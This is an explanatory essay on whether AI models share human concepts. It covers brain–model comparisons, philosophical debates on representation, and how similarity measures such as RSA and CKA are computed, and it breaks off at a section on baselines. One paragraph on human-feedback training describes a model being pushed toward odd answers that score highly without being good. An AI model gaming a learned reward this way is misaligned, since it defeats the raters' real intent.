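# Brain-Like Representations and Non-Human Errors: Do AI Models Share Human Concepts?

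## Two kinds of evidence about a model's concepts

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn from examples to label pictures, transcribe speech or write text. People rely on concepts to do the same tasks. Someone who has the concept of a dog, for example, can spot one in a photograph, follow a story about one and tell it from a wolf. Whether neural networks come to share such concepts is an open question in computer science, neuroscience and philosophy. Researchers use two kinds of evidence to study it. They compare the activity inside a network with that inside other networks and human brains, and they collect mistakes that networks make and people do not.

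A single network can supply both kinds of evidence, predicting neural responses well while classifying images in ways people do not. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested five vision networks that had learned to name the objects in photographs. Three of the five ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks' internal activity predicts recorded neural responses. The researchers adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity late in the network as an ordinary photograph did. Each network gave the resulting image, a "model metamer", the same label as the photograph. People who had to sort these images into sixteen categories did little better than chance. The McGovern Institute's *Study* (2023), a plain-language account of the work, describes most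 of the images as a jumble of random-looking pixels.

### Layers, activation vectors and the space they form

A neural network is a long calculation done in stages called layers. An image enters as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Each unit, or artificial neuron, in the first layer multiplies those numbers by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. The first layer's activations are the input to the second, and so on to the last layer, which in a network that names objects holds one score for each category. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly over many examples until the scores come out right, without anyone writing rules for what each object looks like.

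Researchers look inside a model by recording one layer's activations for a given input. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) compares this to a snapshot of one brain region at one moment. The resulting list of numbers is called an activation vector, or the input's representation at that layer. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. Several thousand numbers fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, but researchers can calculate distances and angles there just as they would in a room.

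Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the formal version. A representation is a function f that assigns to each input x a vector f(x) of n numbers. Its geometry is then a table of comparisons, with one entry for each pair of inputs:

K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩

The angled brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a layer had only three neurons and gave "dog" the vector (3, 2, 0), "wolf" the vector (3, 1, 0) and "jellyfish" the vector (0, 1, 3). The inner product of dog and wolf is 9 + 2 + 0 = 11, while that of dog and jellyfish is 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. The vectors for dog and wolf point in nearly the same direction, and the one for jellyfish points in a very different direction. In a real language model, according to Quanta Magazine, the vector for "dog" lies fairly close to those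 for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

Comparing the individual numbers across networks tells researchers little, because the seventeenth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the seventeenth neuron of another. Reordering the neurons in a layer would not change any entry of the table. Researchers therefore usually compare two networks by asking whether the same inputs lie near each other in both, which Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". The answer depends on the inputs, layers and formula they choose.

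Words become points in much the same way. A language model breaks text into words or pieces of words, looks up a starting vector for each, and revises that vector layer by layer based on the words that came before. "Bank" in a story about a river therefore has a different point from "bank" in a story about a loan, whereas older methods such as GloVe gave each word one fixed vector. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that neuroscientists still use often, each vector has 1,600 numbers. Every layer produces its own vector, so a word has as many points as the model has layers. The models in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* had between 6 and 80 layers.

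A language model can also represent a whole sentence as a single point. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) passed captions of photographs through MPNet, a language model adapted to produce one vector per sentence. They found that a caption's position reflected the objects in the scene, what was happening and the type of scene. When they scrambled the word order, the new vectors correlated at 0.91 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match. A sentence's position in that space therefore depends much more on what the sentence is about than on its grammar.

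Layers also discard information. In a feedforward network, where activity runs only from input to output, two images that produce identical activity at one layer also do so at every later layer. Designers want some of this loss, since a network that recognises dogs should ignore the lighting and the camera angle. Ignoring such differences is called invariance, and Feather and colleagues interpret their noise images as the product of invariances that people do not have.

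### What fMRI and ECoG record

Researchers can't record every neuron in a living human brain, so they compare models with partial measurements of brain activity. The most common method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), in which a volunteer lies in a scanner that tracks the oxygen in the blood. Active neurons use up oxygen, and nearby vessels respond by bringing in more than enough blood to replace it. In the sensory areas where researchers first worked this out, the percentage increase in blood flow was roughly two to four times the percentage increase in oxygen use. The blood in that spot ends up richer in oxygen than before, and the scanner registers the change because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen.

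The method covers the whole brain without surgery, but its measurements are coarse. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, a review, reports that a voxel (the small block of tissue that yields one reading) is usually several millimetres across, and that the response peaks about four to five seconds after the neural event, in which time a storyteller can say a dozen words.

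A change in the fMRI signal also may not mean that oxygen use changed in the direction the signal suggests. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen use in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and recalled their own memories, using MRI measurements of blood flow and of the share of oxygen that the tissue took from the blood. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant fMRI signal, estimated oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This is a bigger problem for claims that a region became more or less active than for tests of whether a network's activity predicts the signal, since a prediction can succeed whichever way the signal points. Even then, the network is predicting a response of the blood supply, which reflects the activity of neurons only indirectly.

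In electrocorticography (ECoG), surgeons lay electrodes on the surface of the brain to record its electrical activity hundreds of times a second, fast enough to follow a story word by word. They do this only for medical reasons. Ojemann, Ramsey and Ojemann (2013) note in their review, *Relation between functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and single neuron*, that the patients usually have epilepsy that drugs do not control.

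*The "Podcast" ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings of this kind from nine patients with 1,330 electrodes in total, some on the surface of the brain and some deeper. Clinicians chose every position solely for the patient's treatment. The standard contacts were about two millimetres wide and five or ten millimetres apart. The researchers extracted the power of each electrode's signal between 70 and 200 cycles per second as an index of how active the nearby neurons were. ECoG thus gives a fairly direct signal with good timing, but only from a few people and from the parts of the brain their doctors needed to monitor.

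### Showing a person and a model the same thing

Comparing a model with a brain requires giving both the same inputs. Zada and colleagues played their patients half an hour of a radio story, a little over 5,000 words, and ran the transcript through GPT-2 XL. They then lined up the two records by when each word began. This gave them two tables with one row per word. One table holds the model's 1,600 numbers for that word, and the other holds the activity at each electrode in the seconds around it. The researchers fitted a regression on half of the story to predict brain activity from the model's numbers, then checked its predictions against the electrode recordings for the other half. This kind of regression is called an encoding model, and it is generally what people mean when they report that a network "predicts the brain".

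The people and the language models received only loosely the same inputs. The patients heard a voice, with its pitch and its pauses, while the language model received typed words. The gap is wider in the work of Doerig and colleagues, where eight people looked at thousands of photographs in a scanner and the language model received captions that other people had written for those photographs. Agreement in such a design can only concern what a caption can convey. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that people still go to art museums when they could just read the catalogue. He makes a similar complaint about comparisons between vision models and language models on captioned pictures, where image and text contain much the same information by design.

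Stories and photographs of everyday scenes are natural stimuli. Neuroscientists who studied language long preferred controlled stimuli, which were single words or sentences that differed in only one respect. Over the past decade many have moved to natural stimuli because these are closer to what brains ordinarily deal with, although the data are harder to interpret. In ordinary photographs, dogs appear with fur, four legs and often a lawn, so a system that responds to fur and a system that responds to the whole animal will agree on nearly all of them. Only an input made for the purpose, such as a dog-shaped figure with the skin of an elephant, will distinguish the two systems. Such inputs can be criticized because neither system would encounter them in normal life.

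### The two arguments

The argument from similar internals starts from the idea that having a concept is, at least in part, grouping things in a certain way, so that a bulldog and a border collie belong together and a jellyfish does not. A system's groupings show up in the geometry of its representations. When a network and a person receive the same natural stimuli, the network's activity predicts a good part of the person's brain activity. Two networks that learned separately also often represent the same stimuli with similar geometries, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Such different learners are unlikely to agree by accident, so on this argument the network has arrived at something close to the human concept.

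A critic can accept all the measurements of agreement between a model and humans and still doubt that they share concepts. The agreement is always partial, and it has been shown only for the inputs tested. It might also come from something both track that falls short of the concept, such as the fur in photographs of dogs.

The argument from non-human errors compares the things a network puts in a category with the things people put in it. Everyone who has the concept of a bear sometimes makes mistakes about bears, at dusk or at a distance, but other people make the same mistakes under the same conditions, so these errors are not evidence of a different concept. The relevant errors are systematic ones that people with the concept don't make, and labeling static "bear" is plausibly one of them. If the network's category includes things that no person would put in it, the two categories have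 different members. On this argument, they are therefore different concepts, even if their internal representations are similar.

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) explains why this reasoning also has a gap. A system's behaviour comes from a representation plus a mapping that turns the representation into an output. Two systems can behave identically while working quite differently inside, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list by different steps. Different behaviour always implies a difference somewhere in the system, but that difference may lie in the representation, the mapping or both. A defender of shared concepts can therefore argue that, in some errors, the model has the concept but a later step mishandles it. How well this reply works depends on the error and on whether the mapping is part of having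 the concept.

Which argument people find more natural partly depends on their field. Sucholutsky and colleagues observe that neuroscientists often study representations for their own sake, while researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning care more about output. Temperament may also matter. Phillip Isola of MIT, the senior author of the Platonic representation paper, told Quanta Magazine that the endeavour of science is "to find the universals" and that differences between models explain less than their similarities. Efros, who has advised three of that paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong and that the differences are more revealing to study.

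### Why the answer matters

Large language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and image models learn from pictures that people took and often captioned. Some researchers hope that these models also acquire the concepts behind that material, including moral ones. A model trained on enough novels, court judgments and letters of apology might then learn the concept of cruelty or of a broken promise, and developers could use that concept to direct the model without defining it. One version of the idea appeals to natural abstractions, which are concepts that very different learners would reach because of how the world is structured.

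Reinforcement learning from human feedback already relies on an assumption of this kind. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers use the second model's scores to train the first. This works as intended to the extent that the second model's scores stay close to the ratings people would give to outputs they haven't seen. That is reasonable to expect if the second model has learned the raters' concept of a good answer. But if what it has learned matches their concept only on ordinary answers, training can push the first model towards strange answers that score highly without being good.

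## What it would mean for a model to share a human concept

A model that predicts people's ratings well for ordinary answers but badly for strange ones has learned something from its raters. Whether it has learned their concept of a good answer depends on what counts as sharing a concept, and people who argue about this often use different standards. The four standards relevant here each compare two systems, A and B, such as a person and a network, on a single concept. The example for all four is the concept of a dog.

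### Four criteria

Agreement on ordinary cases is the easiest criterion to test. Two systems meet it for the concept "dog" if they give the same yes-or-no verdict on whether something is a dog for nearly everything they both commonly encounter. The criterion doesn't require complete agreement because two people would also disagree about some blurred photographs. For example, a person and a network pass if both classify spaniels as dogs and both reject cats and lawnmowers.

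Similarity structure is how a system's representations are arranged relative to each other. Write d_A(x, y) for the distance between A's representations of x and y. In the strictest sense, A and B share similarity structure if d_A(x, y) = c · d_B(x, y) for every pair, where the constant c allows for a difference in scale. A looser version requires only that the order of the distances match, so that if a spaniel is closer to a wolf than to a cat in A, it is in B too. The loosest requires only the same nearest neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that matching the full geometry guarantees matching neighbours, but not vice versa. For example, the wolf may be the dog's nearest neighbour in both systems while the jellyfish is at quite different distances from the dog.

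A concept's inferential role is the set of inferences that lead to it and from it. Someone who hears that Rex is a dog concludes that Rex is an animal, had a mother and will die without water. Someone who hears that both of Rex's parents were dogs concludes that Rex is one. On the strict criterion, two thinkers share a concept only if they accept exactly the same set of these inferences. No two people would meet it, since one of them always knows something about dogs that the other doesn't. Anyone who defines sharing by inferential role therefore needs a way to decide which inferences count.

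Agreement on hard cases has the same formula as agreement on ordinary ones, v_A(x) = v_B(x), but x comes from a set H of new, odd or deliberately chosen cases. H might contain a shaved poodle with painted zebra stripes, a robot dog or the dog-shaped figure with an elephant's skin. Whoever builds H looks for cases that rival ways of sorting would classify differently. People disagree about some of these cases, such as wolf–dog hybrids, so the informative ones are those where people agree with one another but the model might not agree with them.

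### Cases that pull the criteria apart

Suppose one of two dog breeders has red–green colour blindness. Both classify the same animals as dogs, draw the same conclusions about them and would agree about the zebra-striped poodle. Their similarity structures differ, because a red setter's coat and a green blanket look much more alike to the colour-blind breeder, but nobody would say that the two have different concepts of a dog.

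It is less clear whether the colour-blind breeder shares the concept of red. He knows that fire engines and ripe tomatoes are red and that nothing is red and green all over, and he usually gets the colours of familiar objects right. But he fails on an Ishihara plate, where a numeral made of coloured dots differs from its background only in hue. So he matches other people on ordinary cases and on much of the inferential role, but differs from them on similarity structure and on specially chosen cases. He can still understand a witness who says the getaway car was red, and some would say that is enough to have the concept.

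A system that relies on an irrelevant cue can do well on two of the criteria without having anything like the concept. Suppose that every dog in a set of photographs stands on grass and every cat lies on a sofa. System A has a single unit that outputs 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. System B has a single unit that outputs 1 for grass and 0 for anything else. The two systems give the same verdicts on these photographs and the same distances between them, 0 for two dogs or two cats and 1 for a dog and a cat. But system A puts a new photograph of a dog on a sofa at distance 0 from the dogs, while system B puts it at distance 0 from the cats.

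Real networks and brains are far more complicated than this, but researchers can make the same kind of mistake with them. Researchers often compare tables of similarities using a method called representational similarity analysis, and their comparisons of the primate visual system with neural networks have produced contradictory findings. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how such contradictions could arise when researchers draw wrong conclusions about mechanism from these comparisons.

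Experts and novices also differ. A vet and a six-year-old agree about nearly every dog in the park, but the vet may group dogs by skull shape and inherited disease, while the child groups them by size and colour. The vet also infers that chocolate will poison a dog and that a dog could breed with a wolf, and the child infers neither. The child mistakes a raccoon dog, a wild relative of foxes with a masked face, for a raccoon, and the vet does not. The child therefore falls short of the vet on three of the four criteria. Yet the vet understands the child when she says that her dog is ill, and she will accept the vet's word about the raccoon dog.

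The child's case suggests that people count as sharing a concept despite large gaps between them, so it would be unfair to demand a perfect match from a model. But the child's gaps come from knowing less, and correcting her closes them. The grass detector responds to grass rather than dogs, and more photographs of dogs on lawns would never reveal this.

Language models provide a more realistic example of meeting one criterion without meeting another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their internal representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. This similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. If that is right, two models can represent a problem similarly and still draw different conclusions from it.

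### Concepts as positions in a space

The psychologist Roger Shepard gave an early argument for focusing on similarity structure, the pattern of relations among things that the mind has to match. He pointed out that the inner representation of a square should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a taste, but it need not itself be square.

Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on this idea in the 1990s. On his account, a visual system has detectors tuned to a few familiar shapes, and it represents a new shape by how strongly each detector responds. If the detectors for cat, sheep and cow respond and the others do not, the new shape is probably a four-legged animal. The system represents how similar shapes are to one another without needing an internal copy of any of them.

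One problem with the theory is that it needs similarities in the world for the internal similarities to match. *The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* (1998), a commentary on Edelman's work, argues that no similarities in the world are well defined. How alike a dog and a wolf are depends on whether one compares their skulls, their genes or their usefulness to a shepherd. The commentary concludes that the theory relates one description to another, rather than relating a description to the world as intended.

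The philosopher Paul Churchland extended the spatial picture from vision to concepts in general. He illustrated it with a space of faces, in which each dimension is a feature such as nose width and faces that look alike lie close together. He guessed that the real space for faces has at least twenty dimensions. On his view, which philosophers call state-space semantics, concepts are regions of such spaces, and two people have similar concepts when their regions have similar positions.

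Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argued that the spatial picture restates the old problems about meaning without solving them. Closeness in a space depends on its dimensions. If we replace the width of a face's nose with the weight of the face's owner, neighbouring faces no longer look alike, so Churchland needs a reason for choosing one set of dimensions over another. The dimensions also need meanings of their own. If "dog" gets its meaning from its position on a dimension of furriness, furriness must get its meaning in some other way. Churchland answered that dimensions get their meaning from causal links to the world. But if a link to furry things can give meaning to a dimension, a link to dogs could give meaning to "dog" directly, and the space would be unnecessary.

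Fodor and Lepore's most damaging objection is that a position in one space has no meaning in a space with other dimensions. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that mine lacks, so they argue that the notation doesn't define how similar our concepts of Nebraska are. The same problem arises in comparing two networks with different numbers of neurons.

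Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similar concepts would be of much use, even if someone could define similarity between concepts. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger may be very similar to the same landscape without one, but an animal needs to respond to them differently. A model whose concept of danger was close to the human one could go wrong in the same way, because how the two concepts differ matters more than how close they are.

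Some of these objections have weakened with time. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) observes that Fodor and Lepore had in mind a space in which each dimension has a meaning, such as blueness or height. Most of the numbers in a language model's vectors have no nameable meaning, and training sets them without anyone choosing the dimensions. The difficulty of comparing two spaces remains.

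### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed a way around it, which Churchland took up. Their method uses only the distances between points in a network's space, not their positions. Suppose two networks receive the same three pictures. The smaller has two neurons, and its activation vectors are (0, 0) for the dog, (5, 0) for the wolf and (0, 12) for the jellyfish. The larger has three neurons, and its vectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, 4, 5) and (13, 1, 1). The coordinates differ, but in both networks the distance is 5 from dog to wolf, 12 from dog to jellyfish and 13 from wolf to jellyfish. With more pictures and less tidy numbers, researchers list the distances between every pair of pictures in each network and measure how closely the two lists agree.

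Churchland called this "a decisive answer" because the measure works across networks with different wiring, inputs and numbers of neurons. Fodor and Lepore replied that it answers a different question, since the dimensions of a network's space are neurons, while those of a space of concepts are properties such as furriness. Comparing distances shows that two systems are in similar states, but not that similar states have similar meanings, which requires a further argument. Physicalism, the view that the mental is physical, doesn't provide that argument. It implies that two brains in identical states have identical thoughts, but leaves open what follows when their states merely form the same pattern.

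They support this with a case about rocks. Two people place rocks identically on three dimensions, from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. One of them also has a dimension for how alive things are, and believes rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock are surely different, even though they match perfectly on the three dimensions they share.

This case counts against Churchland's suggestion that a small space fits inside a larger one. It is a weaker objection to comparing distances, because that method uses the whole of each space. Somebody who thinks rocks are livelier than turtles should place rocks near animals, and that will change the distances as long as the test includes some animals. But the method has no principle for how large a difference makes a different concept, which was the question about Nebraska.

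Matching distances also leave open what the points represent. A network given recordings of a viola, a cello and a drum could produce the same distances of 5, 12 and 13. Researchers rule this out by giving both networks the same pictures and pairing the dog's point in one with the dog's point in the other. This pairing ties the points to dogs, and the distances show only how the dog relates to the other things in the test.

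The mathematician Max Newman raised a general form of this worry against Bertrand Russell. In any collection with enough members, one can define a relation with any structure one likes, so sharing a structure means very little. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) responds that the objection applies only if any relation will do. Closeness in a space is a particular relation, and matching it is enough for practical work such as pairing the words of two languages. If the words of each language form a cloud with an irregular enough shape, the two clouds fit together well in only one way, and that fit pairs the words without anyone supplying their meanings.

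That is a strong reply to the charge that structural matches are easy to find. But it shows only that two sets of words correspond, and words for different things can correspond. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is an exact copy of Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers isn't H2O. A person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have the same inner states, so every distance matches, yet Putnam holds that only one of them is thinking about water. Carruthers, a philosopher of psychology, accepts that such cases are a challenge but argues that explanations of behaviour need only what the doubles have in common. On his view, a model whose inner organisation matched ours would be much closer to sharing a human concept than it would be on Putnam's.

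Recent comparisons of language models also cover how a word's representation changes with context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the positions of about a thousand words in a model's representation space shifted when the prompt changed. A neutral prompt asked the model to think of the word, while others asked for things like its category or the feelings it evokes. The researchers predicted each word's shift in one model by averaging the shifts of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had shifted in similar ways in a second model. The predictions were better than chance. So the models share some of the ways context changes a word's representation, which is closer to how people use a concept than a fixed position is. But the evidence still consists entirely of relations between words.

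### Saying what a representation is about

The old dispute came back in 2026, when philosophers and computer scientists criticised the conjecture by Huh and colleagues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept the engineer's use of "representation" for any internal encoding. Philosophers use the word for a state that is about something and can therefore be wrong about it. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence of convergence supports claims about representation only in the engineer's sense.

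Suppose a network enters a certain state whenever it receives a picture of a dog, and also when it receives a picture of a horse in poor light. The state might mean "dog", in which case the network is wrong about the horse, or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse", in which case it made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The record of which inputs produce the state fits both readings. Comparing the network with a second one doesn't help, because the second may respond to the horse as well, and then the two will agree whatever their states mean. The problem also affects the argument from non-human errors, because calling it an error when a network labels static "bear" assumes that the label means what people mean by it.

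Neuroscientists face the same puzzle about brains. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, gives the example of the primary visual cortex, which responds strongly to a photograph of a landscape on a computer screen. That response alone doesn't show whether the area detects landscapes, pictures on screens or simple edges. Researchers narrow the options by varying the stimulus. One region responds strongly to faces, but it also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers, so some researchers think it handles whatever a person has learned to tell apart in detail. Like the hard cases described earlier, these tests can eliminate only the possibilities somebody has thought to test.

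Landau and Keren propose teleosemantics as a better approach. It holds that what a state represents depends on its function. On the classical version, a state means "dog" if creatures evolved to use it for responding to dogs, so if a horse triggers it, the state misrepresents the horse as a dog. Networks have no such evolutionary history, so Landau and Keren turn to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who allows learning and design to provide the function. Shea had already argued in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) that what a simple network's states mean depends on the network's inputs, its outputs and how it developed.

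This gives a sensible answer for a classifier trained on varied photographs of dogs and horses and corrected whenever it mistook a horse for a dog. It is less helpful for the grass detector. Training rewarded that system for finding grass and for finding dogs on exactly the same occasions, so its history doesn't settle which was its function. It is also unclear what function to assign to a representation inside a language model trained to predict the next word, since the function might concern dogs or only the word "dog".

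*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) agrees that separately trained models develop similar representations, but objects to saying that they approach "reality". In the conjecture, "reality" is a probability distribution over states of the world, and the paper argues that such a distribution isn't a representation. Models' representations can grow more alike without turning into the distribution. The conjecture is easier to defend if the models are approaching knowledge of that distribution, in the form of a table of how much more often things occur together than chance would predict.

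*Reality and Practice* accepts the measurements and the mathematics, but argues that such a table describes the data. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it treats categories as useful groupings whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways. Words and pictures go together because of what people do with them, within limits set by the physical world. On this view, models are converging on how people used words and pictures when the data were collected. If this is correct, it supports the claim that models share human concepts, since a model needs no access to reality apart from human practice to share a human category. But the agreement could also fade as practices change, which is the worry about convergent abstractions.

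Poldrack gives a reason to think that networks capture more than accidental patterns. A grey-scale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each of which can take 256 levels, so there are far more possible pictures of that size than atoms in the universe. No system could learn to recognise objects by memorising pictures, so one that handles new photographs must have internal states that reflect how the world is organised. This argument counters the suspicion that the states are arbitrary, but it doesn't establish which feature a given state represents, since grass is as much a part of the world's organisation as dogs are.

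### Which criterion each kind of evidence can reach

Scores that compare the geometry of two networks, or of a network and a brain, provide evidence about their similarity structure. Depending on the formula, they might compare the whole geometry or just the nearest neighbours.

An encoding model can predict brain activity well even if the network groups things differently from the brain, because ordinary regression can stretch or shrink any direction in the network's space to fit the recordings. In the two-neuron network above, dividing the second number by 12 would bring the jellyfish to a distance of 1 from the dog, nearer than the wolf at 5, and a regression could predict brain activity equally well from the altered numbers. Success therefore shows that the network's activity contains the information needed to predict the response.

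Accuracy on ordinary photographs or exam questions measures agreement on ordinary cases, where the grass detector also does well. Inferential role is easiest to study in language models, because researchers can ask them, for example, whether every dog had a mother. Researchers also have to check that a model acts on its answers, since models sometimes define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, a failure called Potemkin understanding. A network that only outputs labels draws no such conclusions, so researchers can only study how it assigns the labels.

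Metamers and other constructed inputs test agreement between models and humans on hard cases. They are also the best check on the disjunction problem, since each one can rule out an interpretation of the representation that ordinary photographs leave open. Researchers have to look at what the rest of the network does with the representation, as Landau and Keren recommend, to tell whether a failure lies there or in a later step. If altering a state that seems to stand for dogs also changes the model's inferences about barking, puppies and vets, the researchers have connected part of the model's geometry to an inferential role.

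## How similarity between representations is measured

To claim that two systems share similarity structure, researchers need a formula that turns two sets of activity patterns into one number. Sucholutsky and colleagues mention neuroscientists who use such numbers to find which brain regions correspond between people and other primates, and machine learning researchers who use them to test whether a vision model has learned human-like representations.

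Four measures are common. Each compares two tables like those that Zada and colleagues built, with one row for each of n inputs. Table X has d_x columns, one for each neuron of the first system. Table Y describes the second system and has d_y columns, which may be neurons, voxels or electrodes. The number of columns is called the width of the representation. A measure is invariant to a change in a table if the change doesn't affect the score. All four are invariant to reordering the columns, but they differ in their other invariances.

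### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) follows the same idea as Laakso and Cottrell's method of comparing distances. As *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes it, the dissimilarities between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli fill a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, with zeros on the diagonal because each stimulus is identical to itself. The two halves of the table mirror each other, so n stimuli give n(n−1)/2 separate values. The researcher builds a second table for the other system and correlates the two lists of values:

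RSA(X, Y) = ρ(D_X, D_Y)

Here D_X and D_Y are the two lists, and ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each value with its rank and gives 1 if the ranks agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

Suppose network A has two neurons and responds to a dog with (0, 0), a wolf with (1, 0), a cat with (0, 2) and a jellyfish with (6, 5). Network B has three neurons and responds to the same animals, in that order, with (0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 7). The four animals form six pairs.

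| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 | 2 | 1 |
| dog–cat | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| wolf–cat | 2.24 | 3 | 3.61 | 3 | 0 |
| cat–jellyfish | 6.71 | 4 | 8.31 | 5 | 1 |
| wolf–jellyfish | 7.07 | 5 | 8.12 | 4 | 1 |
| dog–jellyfish | 7.81 | 6 | 9.00 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With m pairs and no ties, Spearman's formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89.

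Most of that score comes from the jellyfish. Shuffling the labels of the three mammals in B could not lower the score below 0.54, because the three distances to the jellyfish would still be the three largest in both networks. A stimulus set with a few very different items can therefore produce a high RSA score even if the two systems differ on everything else.

An RSA score doesn't change if a system's space is rotated, reflected, shifted or scaled equally in all directions. Ranking the distances makes the score even less sensitive to changes in the space. For example, if network A put the jellyfish ten times as far out, at (60, 50), the ranks and the score would stay the same. Some researchers use the correlation between two patterns instead of the straight-line distance. The score then also stays the same if every neuron responds twice as strongly to one stimulus.

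With RSA, neuroscientists also don't have to match neurons to voxels. The review *Representational geometry* notes that this matching can be difficult and generally requires a separate dataset.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of relations between inputs, but it uses similarities and keeps their sizes. In the linear version, the researcher first subtracts each neuron's average over all the inputs, which gives the centred tables X_c and Y_c. The inner product of every pair of rows in X_c goes into an n × n table K_X, and the same calculation on Y_c gives K_Y. The score is

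CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K_X, K_Y⟩ / (‖K_X‖ · ‖K_Y‖)

The angled brackets again stand for the inner product, this time of two whole tables, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1. The same number comes out of a calculation on neurons:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖X_cᵀY_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ · ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖)

Up to a constant factor, the numerator of this version is the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron in one system and each neuron in the other.

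For the four animals, linear CKA is 0.99. The jellyfish lies far from the average in both networks, so it contributes the largest entries to both tables, and the disagreement about cats and wolves barely lowers the score.

Linear CKA does not change when a representation is rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly rescaled, but it does change when only one direction of the space is stretched. Another version replaces the inner product with exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which decreases as the distance between x and y grows. When σ is small, the score depends almost entirely on inputs whose representations are very close together.

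### Mutual nearest neighbours

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap considers only which inputs are close to which. For each input i, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in X, written N_X(i), and its k nearest neighbours in Y. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) · Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues used k = 10. With k = 1 and the four animals, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in A and the cat in B, and the jellyfish's is the cat in A and the wolf in B. The wolf's and the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in both networks. Two of the four animals have the same nearest neighbour in A and B, so the score is 0.5.

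This measure ignores every change that leaves the neighbour lists alone, however much it alters the distances.

The same eight activity patterns have now scored 0.89, 0.99 and 0.5, and all three scores are correct. A claim that two networks are "99% similar" therefore means little unless the measure is named.

### Linear predictivity and the noise ceiling

Linear predictivity is the score of an encoding model, such as the one that Zada and colleagues fitted to half of a radio story (the training set) and checked on the other half (the test set). The fitting finds the weights W that best turn the network's activity into the brain's activity on the training set:

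W* = argmin ‖Y_train − X_train·W‖² + λ‖W‖²

The λ term penalises large weights, which keeps a regression with thousands of inputs from fitting noise. The researcher then uses W* to predict each voxel or electrode v on the test set and correlates the prediction with the recording:

r_v = corr(X_test·W*_v, Y_test,v)

Brain recordings contain noise that no model can predict, so researchers often divide r_v by a noise ceiling. They can estimate the ceiling by presenting the same stimuli twice. Suppose an electrode's two recordings correlate at 0.36. If the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, a perfect prediction of the repeatable part of the signal would correlate with either recording at √0.36 = 0.6. A network with a raw score of 0.3 would then have a normalised score of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The same correction applies to RSA. *Reconstructing feedback representations in the ventral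 visual pathway* divided the correlations between a model's layers and two visual areas by a separate ceiling for each area, because the areas' recordings differed in noise.

Without the penalty, linear predictivity does not change under an invertible linear transformation of the network's space, while CKA can. It is also the only one of the four measures that depends on which side predicts the other, as a network may predict a voxel well when the voxels predict the network badly.

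### Why a raw score needs a baseline

Two systems with nothing in common should score zero, but some measures give them scores far above zero. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*: the width of the representations and the number of layers researchers search.

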